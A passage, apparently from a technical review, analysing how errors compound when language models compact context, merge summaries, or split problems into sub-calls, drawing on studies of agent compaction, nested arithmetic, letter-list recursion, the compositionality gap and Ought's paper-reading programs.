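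The last column shows what would have been left if every compaction had dropped the same share of the remaining rules as the first:

| Compaction | Rules missing, of 3 | Share of rules kept | Share kept at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.92 | 69% | 69% |
| 10th | 1.93 | 36% | 3% |
| 15th | 2.41 | 20% | 0.4% |
| 30th | 2.65 | 12% | Practically 0% |

The loss continues after the first compaction but slows sharply. A rule that survives one summary may be more likely to survive the next, which would violate the assumption that every fact has the same keep rate.

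These averages also mix three very different models. Claude Opus 4.6's summaries lacked 0.51 rules on average, GPT-5.4's lacked 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex's lacked 2.73. Across all the benchmarks, at the lowest threshold for triggering compaction, the Claude model compacted about five times per run, GPT-5.4 about 15 times and GPT-5.3-Codex about 28 times. The later rows therefore come mostly from the models that lose the most rules. Missing rules would increase down the table even if no model lost anything after its first compaction. Salle and colleagues attribute the rise to compounding, but the pooled figures can't show how much of it compounding caused.

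Task scores held up far better than the rules did. On three demanding benchmarks, compacting more often made no measurable difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.4 did not get worse even in runs with 16 or more compactions. GPT-5.3-Codex's scores, however, declined from about eight compactions onward. On a test of replicating research papers, it scored 0.38 with the lowest threshold and about 0.60 with higher ones.

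Salle and colleagues attribute the difference between rules and scores to what the agent can reread. Its code and notes are on disk, so it can recover anything about them that the summary left out. In the repair formula, s is above 0 for anything in those files and 0 for a rule that existed only in the deleted messages. Real coding sessions had the same pattern after a single compaction. Summaries dropped 6% of users' requirements about what to build, but 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of limits on what the agent could touch.

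Giving agents access to the lost text did not improve their scores. When the software saved the full history to a file and mentioned the file in the summary, GPT-5.3-Codex's score on the replication test fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. An agent that doesn't know a rule is missing has little reason to look for it. Wang and colleagues got better results by extracting instructions from the history, keeping them separate from the summary and attaching them to it afterward, which preserved over 90% of the instructions.

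### Running and merged summaries in dialogue and retrieval

In dialogue, merging summaries in a tree did slightly worse than incremental updating, of which compaction is one form, even though a tree should in theory protect early facts better. *Don't Scroll Back* (Min and Song, 2026) studied summaries of the latest part of a long conversation, where people often refer to things they said much earlier. Each method had 1,024 tokens to store useful context from a history of 7,000 to 160,000 tokens. The paper then measured how many of the unexplained references the stored text could resolve.

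| Stored context | References it could resolve |
|---|---|
| Merged summary | 32% |
| Running summary | 36% |
| Most recent turns | 41% |
| Passages similar to the latest part | 54% |
| Passages chosen to explain specific references | 70% |
| Full history, cut if too long | 84% |

A running summary of the longest histories is updated dozens of times, while a merged summary goes through only a few levels of merging, so the number of rewrites can't explain this order. Space and relevance probably mattered more, since both kinds of summary had to cover the whole conversation in 1,024 tokens without regard to which details the latest messages would need. The running summary may have had a small advantage because it favors recent material, and the recent turns alone did better than either summary.

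Summaries written with either kind of compressed memory were also less faithful, scoring between 0.71 and 0.75, against 0.87 to 0.90 for summaries that used retrieved passages. Min and Song developed the method in the fifth row themselves, but their comparison of running and merged summaries does not depend on it.

*ConCise* (2026) proposes a way to avoid repeated rewriting in systems that search several times before answering a question. After each search, the model adds a conclusion to a list and leaves the earlier ones unchanged. The argument for this is that, by the data-processing inequality, a running summary that has lost an early fact can't regain it through rewriting unless a later search finds it again. *ConCise* also describes a steady decay, but that doesn't follow, because the inequality allows a rewrite that loses nothing. Conclusions in the list don't deteriorate once written,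 but the list can't restore what they left out, and it grows with every search.

*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmentation as Synthesis* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct case for trees. Its system retrieves passages for a question and merges them in pairs until they fit a set length. Reducing N passages to M takes N − M merges. If the system merges one pair at a time, it may rewrite the same passage in every merge. If it merges all the pairs at once and then repeats, each passage is rewritten only about log₂(N/M) times. For 40 passages reduced to five, that is three rewrites instead of as many as 35.

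Parallel merging improved the answers somewhat on three sets of questions that require combining facts from several passages. It raised F1, which here measures the words an answer shares with the reference answer, by at least 4% with the simpler of two ways of choosing pairs and by 0.5% to 1.5% with the other. On a fourth set, it made the answers slightly worse. Parallel merging also made the system up to 2.3 times as fast.

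These experiments do not isolate the effect of fewer rewrites, because switching to parallel merging also changes which passages the system combines, and better pairing alone could raise the score. The figure of N − M is a worst case, and Guo and colleagues did not report how often the one-at-a-time version rewrote each passage. Their prompts also told the model to copy relevant sentences word for word, which should make each extra rewrite less harmful than a fresh summary. They scored only the final answers and did not measure how much information each rewrite lost. A cleaner test would keep the pairs the same, rewrite some of the merged passages additional times, and count the facts lost.

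## Tasks with exact answers: nested arithmetic and letter lists

A sum or a string of letters is either right or wrong, so a program can check every step in a tree as well as the final answer. With summaries, people or other models had to judge each version. The compounding formulas also fit exact tasks well, because one wrong step almost always makes the final answer wrong.

EleutherAI, a research group known for openly available language models, described an early experiment of this kind in *A Preliminary Exploration into Factored Cognition with Language Models*. The undated post was online by June 1, 2022, when a note added to New Savanna's *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022) mentioned it. The experiment used GPT-3, which was bad at arithmetic. According to *NN Inner Monologue*, early users found in July 2020 that GPT-3 failed at most simple multiplications but could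 solve them when the prompt set up a fictional dialogue in which a character worked through them step by step.

Current models do these sums easily, so the percentages are out of date. The way the errors compounded is still informative, because it is easy to see in a model that makes many mistakes.

### Sums inside brackets

The first task was to evaluate expressions such as (2 + (5 − 1) × 8) × 9. The calculation has to start with the innermost parentheses. Here, 5 − 1 is 4, 4 × 8 is 32, 2 + 32 is 34, and 34 × 9 is 306. EleutherAI generated the expressions at random and controlled how many levels of nesting they had.

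Every prompt contained ten solved examples. For direct answers, the examples gave only the expression and the result. For stepwise answers, they showed the whole expression rewritten after each operation, and GPT-3 could write as many steps as fit in 256 tokens. The number after the last equals sign counted as its answer.

Stepwise answers use more tokens, which gives the model more computation before its final answer. To control for this, EleutherAI padded some of the direct prompts with spaces to the same length. GPT-3 did slightly worse with the padding at every level, so the benefit came from the written intermediate results.

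The fourth column compares EleutherAI's results with a formula in which every level has the same risk of error as the first. EleutherAI did not make this comparison.

| Levels of nesting | Direct answers right | Stepwise answers right | Stepwise, at a constant rate per level | Malformed stepwise responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.40% | 66.35% | 66% | 4.50% |
| 2 | 4.40% | 39.45% | 44% | 25.75% |
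| 3 | 1.60% | 17.20% | 29% | 46.25% |

Writing out the steps made a correct answer about four times as likely at one level of nesting and almost eleven times as likely at three. Accuracy with written steps still fell faster than a constant rate would predict, and adding the third level reduced it more than adding the second.

Malformed responses explain most of the extra fall. A response was malformed if it had the wrong number of steps or contained a step that a program could not read, usually because the brackets did not match. Among the other responses, at most 69%, 53% and 32% were right at the three levels. These shares are upper limits because a malformed response could still end in the right number. They are close to what a constant rate would give, which is 48% at the second level and 34% at the third. GPT-3's handling of brackets therefore got worse much faster than its arithmetic,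 which declined at about the expected pace.

EleutherAI thinks the ten examples may not have made the format clear enough. Formatting errors are also the easiest kind to catch, because a program can count brackets and repeat the call, but can only detect a wrong sum by doing the sum itself.

In the well-formed responses, the share of wrong steps rose from 34% at one level of nesting to 59% at two and 80% at three. Most of the wrong steps probably carried an earlier mistake forward, which EleutherAI saw happen often. EleutherAI attributes the increase to individual steps becoming too complex for the model, but the figures do not support that very well. If each step had an independent 80% chance of a new mistake, fewer than 1% of three-step solutions would be right, whereas GPT-3 got 17% of the three-level expressions right.

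In this test, GPT-3 did all the steps in one call, with its earlier steps in context, so the process was a chain of reasoning rather than a tree of separate calls.

### Functions that call other functions

The second task did use a tree. Each problem defined a series of functions, each in terms of the one before. One of the published prompts has these:

f(x) = 4(x − 1) + 4(x + 2)

g(x) = 5f(x + 2) + 2f(x − 1)

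h(x) = g(x + 3) + 2g(x − 3)

To find g(3), a first call to GPT-3 lists the values needed, f(5) and f(2). Further calls calculate these as 44 and 20, and a composition step then computes 5 × 44 + 2 × 20 = 260. Finding a value of h takes two values of g and four of f, so the tree has seven nodes. When a node needs several operations, GPT-3 writes them out as in the first task.

EleutherAI labels its results depths 1, 2 and 3, which presumably stand for f, g and h. The last two columns are again calculated from the 22.0% in the first row. One assumes that every node must be right and that errors are independent. The other assumes a single chance of failure per level, regardless of its number of nodes.

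| Function | Nodes | Direct answers right | Tree answers right | Predicted, one risk per node | Predicted, one risk per level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 1 | 2.8% | 22.0% | 22% | 22% |
| g | 3 | 0.6% | 5.7% | 1.1% | 4.8% |
| h | 7 | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.002% | 1.1% |

Accuracy fell much faster here than with nested expressions, as EleutherAI points out, if the comparison is per added level. But each level also more than doubled the number of nodes, and accuracy fell far more slowly than it would if every node had to be right. For seven nodes at 22% each, that formula predicts about one correct tree in 40,000, while nearly one in a hundred was correct.

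The results are much closer to one risk of error per level. A likely reason is that all the nodes on a level use the same function. Some functions are easy, such as multiplying everything by 1, and a model that can apply a function correctly to one input can probably do so for the next. Errors then cluster in the problems with hard functions, so they were almost certainly not independent.

Repeated calls may also have helped. Another published prompt defines h(x) as 5g(x + 2) + 2g(x + 2), so both calls to g have the same input. If GPT-3 gives the same answer both times, there are fewer separate chances for error. But repetition can't fully explain the result. Even if every g had called f twice with the same input, the formula that assumes independent errors would predict 4.8%, below the 5.7% that GPT-3 achieved.

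Three rows are little data for fitting a formula, and the last row is especially uncertain. Its 0.9% would be nine problems if each row had 1,000, a number consistent with the rounding.

The published prompts also contain mistakes that may have lowered the scores. One composition example gives f(5) as 5 but then uses the correct value, 44, in the calculation. The example was supposed to teach GPT-3 how to use the sub-answers it received, but the calculation ignores one. Another example writes 4 × 8 + 4 × 11 as 35 + 38 and still gives the correct total, 76. In the prompt for splitting, the worked examples call f with different inputs from those in the definition of g above them. If the experiment used the prompts in this form, some of the composition errors came from the instructions, and scores on g and h would have dropped more than scores on f, which has no sub-answers to combine.

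### Word problems, where splitting gave no help

EleutherAI then tested GPT-3 on MathQA, a set of word problems with five answer options each, where guessing gives 20%. GPT-3 did little better than guessing, scoring 21.81% with no examples, 20.77% with five examples and one step, and 22.48% with five examples and two steps.

A word problem may require knowing how distance, speed and time are related, but the written solutions in the dataset often don't state such relations. A model that copies their style still has to do the hard reasoning in a single step. EleutherAI also blames noise in the data. Either way, the result fits the requirement that the parts be easier than the whole. GPT-3 could often do the sums produced by splitting an expression, but it couldn't do the steps produced by splitting these solutions.

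When a model can already do the steps of a problem, making those steps more reliable can help as much as using a far larger model. *NN Inner Monologue* suggests that if accuracy on each step of a five-step problem rises from 90% to 99%, a model answering directly might have to be more than ten times as large to match the gain.

### Picking letters from a list

EleutherAI's problems got deeper and larger at the same time. In 2025, Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues varied problem size and had Llama 3 70B split the problems itself. They also separately measured the accuracy of splitting, solving and merging.

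In the letter task, the model receives a list of words and must return the letter at a given position in each. For the second letters of Gladys, Rathav and Miya, the answer is "l a i". The lists had 5, 10, 20, 50, 70 or 90 words, with 100 lists of each size, and an answer counted as correct only if every letter was right. The task suits recursion because each half of a list can be solved without the other.

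A call that splits a list has to copy all the necessary words and instructions into each sub-problem, because the calls that solve the sub-problems never receive the original problem. A call can also mark a problem as small enough to solve directly.

The recursive system was compared with single calls in which the model reasoned in writing. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model works through the list before giving its answer. In least-to-most prompting, it starts with two words and adds the others one at a time, restating the growing string each time, which makes the output long. At 90 words, least-to-most calls produced about 7,400 tokens each, while calls in the recursive system averaged under 600.

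To match the methods on computation, Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues let the direct methods try each problem several times and had the model choose the most consistent answer. They counted an output token as three input tokens. By that measure, the direct methods used at least as much computation as recursion at every size, and 2.5 to 3.2 times as much for lists of 90 words in the first test. Having the model choose may have lowered the direct methods' accuracy a little, because counting identical answers with a program is more reliable.

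Direct attempts did better than recursion on short lists but worse on long ones, as Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues had expected. Recursion overtook the best direct method somewhere between lists of 20 and 50 words when the prompts included worked examples of the letter task, and somewhere between 10 and 20 words when the examples came from other tasks, such as arithmetic and general-knowledge questions.

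Recursion sometimes beat a single call while still getting most answers wrong. With examples from other tasks, it got only 42% of the 50-word lists and 11% of the 90-word lists right, but the direct attempts did even worse.

The third test, length reversal, has steps that depend on each other. The model replaces each word with its number of letters and then reverses the order, so "hush, oceanic, lie" becomes "3, 7, 4". The call that split the problem could use a label to stand for another sub-problem's answer, as in "Reverse the following list: {P-1}", and the software filled in the answer once it was available. Recursion began to outperform chain-of-thought between five and seven words, earlier than in the other two tests. The system made about nine calls per problem at every size from 5 to 20 words, so its advantage on longer lists did not come from making more calls.

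### Which step limited the result

When the prompts had worked examples of the letter task, each kind of step was very accurate up to 70 words:

| Words | Splits right | Leaves right | Merges right | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| 10 | 100% | 97% | 98% | 91% |
| 20 | 100% | 98% | 97% | 85% |
| 50 | 100% | 98% | 97% | 80% |
| 70 | 100% | 98% | 96% | 84% |
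| 90 | 94% | 87% | 94% | 45% |

Errors on the 50-word lists compounded in the ordinary way. Every kind of step was right at least 97% of the time, but each list took about 20 calls, and a fifth of the final answers were wrong.

The sudden drop at 90 words has a different cause. The number of calls per list fell from about 20 at 50 words to between nine and ten at 70 and 90, which suggests that the model cut the longest lists into only about four pieces. For 70-word lists, that meant pieces of 17 or 18 words, which the model could still handle. For 90-word lists, the pieces had 22 or 23 words, and leaf accuracy fell from 98% to 87%. At 87%, four leaves are all correct only 57% of the time. Leaf errors limited the result, but the leaves were hard because the model stopped splitting too soon, and another level of splitting might have helped.

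With examples from other tasks, the number of calls fits a pattern in which lists of 5 and 10 words have a tree with two leaves and one merge, and all longer lists have trees of depth 2. The final accuracy can therefore be compared with what the every-node formula predicts from the measured accuracy of each kind of step. Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues report the accuracies; the leaf and merge counts and the predictions are calculated from their figures. The table omits splits because they were always right.

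| Words | Leaves | Merges | Leaves right | Merges right | Final answers predicted | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 97% | 96% | 90% | 93% |
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 93% | 99% | 86% | 85% |
| 20 | 4 | 3 | 92% | 96% | 63% | 71% |
| 50 | 9 | 4 | 92% | 93% | 35% | 42% |
| 70 | 16 | 5 | 93% | 85% | 14% | 28% |
| 90 | 16 | 5 | 90% | 81% | 6% | 11% |

The formula predicts accuracy well for the small trees, but for the large ones it predicts only about half the actual accuracy. Errors may have clustered in the harder lists, or some merges may have corrected them.

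Accuracy fell from 71% at 20 words to 11% at 90 while the depth stayed at 2, so depth can't explain most of the decline in this table. The number of leaves increased up to 70 words, and the strings to be merged got longer throughout. Between 70 and 90 words, accuracy fell by more than half even though the number of calls stayed the same.

Leaf accuracy hardly changed with list length, because the pieces stayed at around five words. Merge accuracy fell from 99% at 10 words to 81% at 90, so a constant error rate is a good assumption for these leaves but not for the merges.

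That 81% is also an average over merges of very different sizes. For a 90-word list, four merges each join the letters of 22 or 23 words, and the last one joins all 90. Merges in the 20-word trees were right 96% of the time. If the four smaller merges were equally accurate, the last merge would have been right only about 21% of the time. The same calculation gives 41% for 70-word lists and 84% for 50-word lists.

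On this estimate, leaf errors were the main limit on accuracy for lists of up to 50 words. All nine leaves of a 50-word list were right about 47% of the time, and all four merges about 74%. At 70 and 90 words, leaf and merge errors reduced accuracy by roughly the same amount, and most merge errors happened in the final step. The estimate depends on the smaller merges being as easy in a large tree as in a small one, which seems reasonable because the strings are about the same length.

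To join five short strings of letters, Llama 3 had to copy 90 letters without dropping one, and the examples in its prompt did not show the letter task. With examples of that task, merging was 94% accurate at the same size, but those trees had fewer calls, so the figure is not strictly comparable with the accuracy without them. A program could have done the merging without these errors, though that works only when the rule for combining the answers is known in advance.

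### Merges that solve the problem again

Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues give an example in which a leaf call gets its sub-problem wrong and the merge copies the wrong letters into the final answer. They found this kind of leaf error to be common. In another example, the merge detects an error and the final answer is right.

The second example begins with a bad split. The model should refer to another sub-problem by its label, but if it gets the notation wrong, the software doesn't recognize the reference. A leaf can then receive "Reverse the following list:" without the list, which is a clear case of lost context. The next sub-problem depends on that leaf's answer, so it goes wrong too.

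The merge can recover because its input includes the original problem, with the complete list of words, and the text of each sub-problem, as well as the sub-answers. An empty sub-problem is easy to recognize as a mistake. Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues observed that in such cases the model ignored the sub-answers and solved the whole problem directly.

However, the repair is only as good as a direct attempt at the same problem, so s in the repair formula is at most about S, the accuracy of a single call. Near the leaves, where a merge covers about ten words, a fresh attempt will usually succeed. At the root of a 90-word tree, a fresh attempt means doing the whole task in one call, and the system split the task because one call couldn't do it. Such repairs are therefore most useful low in the tree and for problems near the size at which splitting starts to help.

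The model also has to detect that something is wrong. An empty list is obviously wrong, but "l a y" looks just as plausible as "l a i", and the only way to find the wrong letter is to count through "Miya" again. A merge that checked every letter would repeat all of the leaf work. A model allowed to change sub-answers can also change correct ones, as Llama 3 8B did with its answers to math problems when asked whether it was sure.

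Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues do not report how often merges repaired or spoiled an answer. At 70 words, predicted accuracy was 14% and actual accuracy was 28%. Frequent repairs could explain the difference, but so could clustered errors. Running the same trees without the sentence in the merging prompt that allows the model to fix mistakes would help distinguish between these explanations.

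## Which sub-answers models found hardest to use

A composition step can fail because it receives a wrong sub-answer or because it misuses correct ones. These failures need different remedies, since improving the composition step can't recover a fact that every leaf missed, and more accurate leaves don't help if the step ignores their answers. In the letter lists, a program could tell the two failures apart by checking every call. For questions about the world, researchers usually ask a model the sub-questions separately, keep the cases where it answers them all correctly, and count how often it still gets the original question wrong.

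### Right about the parts, wrong about the whole

*Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (Press, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gave the name "compositionality gap" to the share of questions a model gets wrong among those for which it answers every sub-question correctly. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) reports the 2022 figure as about 40%. Having the model write out its reasoning narrowed the gap, and having it ask and answer explicit follow-up questions narrowed it further.

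*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) describes the failure as a model getting x → f(x) and f(x) → g(f(x)) right but x → g(f(x)) wrong. For example, the model can name a book's author and give that author's year of birth, but it can't give the year when asked about the book's author without being told the name. The size of the gap depends on which questions are counted. If a model gets both parts right for 50 questions out of 100 but gets the combined question wrong for 20 of those 50, the gap is 40% of the 50 but only 20% of all the questions.

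The gap is an imperfect measure of how well models use sub-answers in a decomposition tree. A composition step in a tree receives the sub-answers as input, but the gap is measured by giving the model only the question. The model then has to recall the first fact and use it to look up the second, often without writing anything down.

*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested large open models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families, with reasoning switched off, on combining facts from memory and facts given in the prompt. It used only questions whose separate facts the model could recall. When a question combined two facts from memory, the models still got only 37% to 64% right. When the prompt contained the facts, under invented names and mixed with 16 decoy chains, they got every two-fact question and at least 94% of three-fact questions right. The advantage shrank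 in longer chains, and with six facts in the prompt, accuracy was between 4% and 29%.

The order of computation inside a model may explain the difference. A model processes text through a fixed series of layers. According to earlier research reviewed in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), a model often retrieves the first fact correctly, but its later layers fail to use it. If the first answer is already in the text, the second lookup can start from the first layer.

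The strongest models have become better at combining facts from memory. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked models questions such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death, and required an immediate answer. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-fact questions correctly, Claude Opus 4 31% and Gemini 3 Pro 60%. All the models scored at or near chance on four-fact questions. Small models still have a gap between knowing facts and combining them, about as large as in 2022. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), three models with one to two billion parameters knew nearly every fact in 20 two-fact questions but missed eight or nine of the questions.

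### Combining more facts at once

*Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on comparing the dates of historical events, such as ranking the moon landing, the discovery of penicillin, the invention of the telephone and the end of World War I. A question counted only if the model answered each sub-question correctly and also gave each fact correctly in several wordings. Of the cases that passed on the sub-questions alone, 15% to 44% failed when the facts were also tested in several wordings. Part of the gap usually found between answering the sub-questions and answering the whole question therefore comes from unreliable knowledge of the individual facts.

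Among the questions that passed both tests, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct missed 12% of those with two facts, 70% of those with four or seven, 79% of those with six or nine, and 81% of those with eight or eleven. Ranking four events takes four leaves and one composition step, a tree of depth 1, so this result is about wide merges, although Yu and colleagues call the number of facts "depth". It fits the letter-list results, where merges became less accurate as they had to join more letters.

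The type of merge also mattered. With four facts, Qwen3-8B missed 38% of the questions about which events came after a given one and 93% of the rankings, though these rates come from only 13 and 14 questions, respectively. Patel and colleagues (2022) found no direct link between the number of sub-questions and performance.

Qwen3-8B corrected 23 of the 32 failures when its reasoning mode was on and it wrote out its reasoning. It then got rankings wrong only 4% of the time, but still missed 53% of the questions about which events came later.

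A weaker model often failed even when it was given the facts. Yu and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 165 questions about invented families, places and quantities, with all the facts in the prompt. It answered every sub-question correctly in only 36 cases. The results for the separate question types imply that it still got the overall question wrong in 28 of those 36, or 78%, though the reported overall rate is 88.9%. By either figure, it did far worse than the larger models in Detkov and colleagues' test, which were nearly perfect.

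### Ought's three tasks on scientific papers

Reppert and colleagues wrote programs that answered questions about research papers for Elicit, Ought's research assistant, and studied where those programs failed. Their tool, ICE, recorded the input and output of every call, so they could trace a wrong answer to the step where it began. They then changed that step, ran the program again and repeated the process. For the final scores, they used papers they had not used during development.

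In the first step of each program, a small ranking model picked the paragraph that best matched the question. This paragraph was in effect the only sub-answer. In the second step, text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, answered from the paragraph or reported that it did not contain the answer.

| Task | First program | Final program | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the placebo in a medical trial | 25% | 65% | 20 |
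| Report how well participants kept to the treatment | 53% | 70% | 135 |
| Answer questions about language-processing papers | 38% | 69% | 100 |

A placebo is a dummy treatment that keeps participants from knowing whether they are getting the real one. The program had to decide whether a trial used a placebo before describing it. The first program got this wrong for 14 trials, all of which had a placebo. In ten of them, the selected paragraph contained no evidence of a placebo. In the other four, the paragraph mentioned a placebo without fully describing it, and the answering step failed to conclude that the trial had used one.

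Reppert and colleagues fixed this by asking the question of every paragraph and combining the replies with a fixed rule. Accuracy on 48 trials rose from 71% to 98%, but a keyword search reached 94%, so the high score is weak evidence that the task needed a language model. The search described the placebo correctly only 10% of the time. Details of the placebo were often scattered through the paper, and the final program did better because its answering step received several relevant paragraphs.

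Adherence to the treatment was harder to look up because papers describe it in many ways. Of the first program's 64 errors, 51 were false reports that the paper did not mention adherence. The traces showed that all 51 began in the selection step. The answering step correctly found no adherence information in the paragraph it was given, but the information was elsewhere in the paper.

The papers gave adherence information for only 56 of the 135 groups of participants, so a program that always replied "not mentioned" would have scored 59%, more than the first program's 53%.

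Reppert and colleagues also gave the original answering step the correct passages, and accuracy rose to 77%. Selecting passages perfectly would therefore have removed about half of the errors, but the rest occurred even with the correct passages.

### Which repairs worked

The most useful change to selection was to have text-davinci-002 judge the paragraphs itself. For each one, the program calculated how probable the model found a standard sentence saying that the excerpt did not mention the answer. The score was the geometric mean of the probabilities of the sentence's t tokens:

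(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

A low score meant that the paragraph probably contained an answer, so the program kept the paragraphs that scored below a threshold and passed them on in their original order. It found 76% of the relevant adherence paragraphs, up from 9%, but the accuracy of the final answers rose only from 53% to 61%.

The other rows in this table each add one change to that improved selection. "Groups" are the groups of participants that a trial compares.

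| Program | Trials named correctly | Groups named correctly | Adherence correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original program | 40% | 55% | 53% |
| Improved selection | 55% | 78% | 61% |
| Second round of selection | 60% | 70% | 54% |
| Missing context added in brackets | 65% | 75% | 54% |
| Examples for the selection step | 65% | 72% | 55% |
| Examples for the answering step | 70% | 86% | 70% |

Only the last change, adding examples, helped on all three measures. The examples paired passages with expert-written answers, which showed how much detail to include. Without them, the program correctly reported that two groups had "good compliance" with a food supplement but left out a figure a reader would want, the average daily intake. With them, it included that figure, about 400 kcal.

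In the second round of selection, the model reread the chosen paragraphs together and discarded some. When the task was to name trials, this raised the share of selected paragraphs that were relevant from 14% to 29%, but lowered the share of relevant paragraphs that were selected from 77% to 54%. Reppert and colleagues had noticed that the answering step coped fairly well with irrelevant paragraphs, so an extra paragraph was usually less harmful than a missing one.

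The final program made fewer adherence errors, and they were of different kinds:

| Adherence error | First program | Final program |
|---|---|---|
| Reported existing information as missing | 51 | 18 |
| Gave an answer when the paper had none | 6 | 12 |
| Made an unsupported statement | 4 | 0 |
| Left out a detail | 3 | 0 |
| Included irrelevant information | 1 | 6 |
| Answered a different question | 0 | 4 |

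The final program had more text and misused more of it. In one case, it answered the adherence question with the statement that each of 149 children "was followed up for two years", which describes the length of the study rather than adherence.

The same program, with examples from the new subject, raised accuracy on the language-processing papers from 38% to 69%, so the repairs also worked outside medical trials. The program needed a selection step because the model could take only 4,096 tokens, too few for most papers. A current model can read a whole paper in one call, which removes that step and the false reports it caused. Selection is still necessary when a question covers thousands of papers.

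### Ambiguous answers, missing answers and missing context

The evidence suggests six kinds of sub-answer that cause trouble. The last column follows from the definitions and is not a measurement.

| Sub-answer | Problem | What the composition step could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | The sub-question has several valid answers | Usually nothing |
| "Not found" | A call reports that its text lacks the answer | The gap, but not whether the answer is elsewhere |
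| Dependent on unstated context | The answer makes sense only with text the step lacks | Sometimes an unclear reference |
| Wrong but confident | A false answer looks like a true one | Nothing, unless another sub-answer conflicts |
| Contradictory | Two sub-answers seem incompatible | The conflict, but not which one is right |
| Correct but ignored | The step has the right answer and fails to use it | Nothing is wrong with the input |

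No study compares all six kinds of sub-answer in one system. False "not found" reports caused the most adherence errors in Ought's first program, but the most common problem is not necessarily the hardest to handle. Ranking the six by difficulty would require knowing how often a composition step fails when it receives each kind.

Correct sub-answers can be useless when a sub-question has several valid answers. Min, Zhong and colleagues (2019) give an example in *Multi-hop Reading Comprehension through Question Decomposition and Rescoring*, a question about which actor and comedian from *The Office* starred in *Stories USA*. Their system splits it into one question about the cast of *Stories USA* and another about an actor and comedian from *The Office*. The second has several valid answers, and a call that returns only one may name the wrong person for the original question. Questions like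 this, which ask for something that meets two conditions, made up 23% of the 184 multi-step questions they examined. Their system tries several ways of splitting each question and chooses among the final answers.

*Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent example. Asked how large the most populous city in Punjab is, GPT-5.1 named Lahore and gave an area of 1,772 km², but the reference answer was 310 km². Lahore is the largest city in Pakistan's Punjab province, while Ludhiana is the largest in India's Punjab state. If the question was about the Indian state, the first sub-answer fit the wording but named the wrong city, and calculating Lahore's area more carefully would not have helped. Neither paper gives a rate for errors due to ambiguity.

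A "not found" reply about a passage is hard to use because the information may be elsewhere in the document. In one adherence case, the program replied "not mentioned", although the paper reported that doctors had performed 52 of 53 planned operations. But the program could not disregard such replies, since most of the groups really had no adherence information. The rule for placebos worked better because it treated a paragraph that didn't mention placebos as no evidence either way. It took the lack of a mention to mean there was no placebo only if no paragraph mentioned one.

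Even when Ought's answering step had the correct passages, missing context caused some errors. For example, a paragraph could list a trial's groups without identifying the trial. Adding the missing context in square brackets had mixed results. Reppert and colleagues credit it with better answers about both trials and groups than the original program gave. Compared with improved selection alone, however, it helped with trials but lowered the scores for groups and adherence. They attribute the weak adherence result to added noise, since most adherence passages already made sense on their own.

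### The cost of separate calls

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) measured what happens when calls don't share context. A model related to Claude 1.3 was given 1,200 multiple-choice questions. In one method, it wrote and answered sub-questions in a single call. In another, it answered each sub-question in a separate call that didn't include the original question, and a final call combined the answers.

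They also tested whether the reasoning was faithful, meaning it reflected how the model reached its answer. One test inserted a mistake into the reasoning to see whether the answer changed. Another added misleading cues to the prompt, such as a user suggesting a wrong answer.

| Method | Accuracy | Answers changed by an inserted mistake | Points lost to misleading cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6% | 11.3 |
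| Sub-questions in one call | 85.6% | 28.7% | 16.0 |
| Sub-questions in separate calls | 81.8% | 33.6% | 3.6 |

Splitting the question within a single call barely lowered the score. Using separate calls lowered it by another 3.8 points but gave much better protection from misleading cues, because those cues did not reach the calls that answered the sub-questions. Separation also removes useful context. While developing their prompts, Radhakrishnan and colleagues had to correct sub-questions that were unanswerable without the original question.

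Madhwal and colleagues found a similar loss in a newer model. They had models answer each question directly, work through sub-questions in one call, or answer the same sub-questions in separate calls. They checked every split by hand to rule out bad plans. Compared with direct answering, using one call changed GPT-5.1's accuracy by less than half a point on average across six sets of questions, while separate calls lowered it by 3.7 points. The one-call prompts also included worked examples, so separating the calls may not explain the whole difference. Llama 3.3 70B gained about 11 points with either method, perhaps because splitting helped the weaker model more than the lost context hurt it.

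Splitting an easy question into sub-questions can also lower a model's score. In *Self-Questioning Vision-Language Models*, Amjith (2026) trained a small model to write sub-questions about photographs. On simple pictures of geometric shapes, it scored 97.6% when it answered directly and 81.0% when it had to write sub-questions first.

### Confident mistakes and contradictions

A confident mistake at one step can make a correct answer at the next step useless. In one of Madhwal and colleagues' examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked when the cover artist of *The Savage Frontier* was born. It named Keith Parkinson instead of Larry Elmore as the artist, then gave a date of birth for Parkinson. It answered correctly when asked the original question directly.

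Some systems produce such mistakes by design. The reading model that Min and colleagues used estimates how likely each paragraph is to lack the answer, then answers from the paragraph where that likelihood is lowest. The next step therefore receives an answer even when none of the paragraphs contains the right one.

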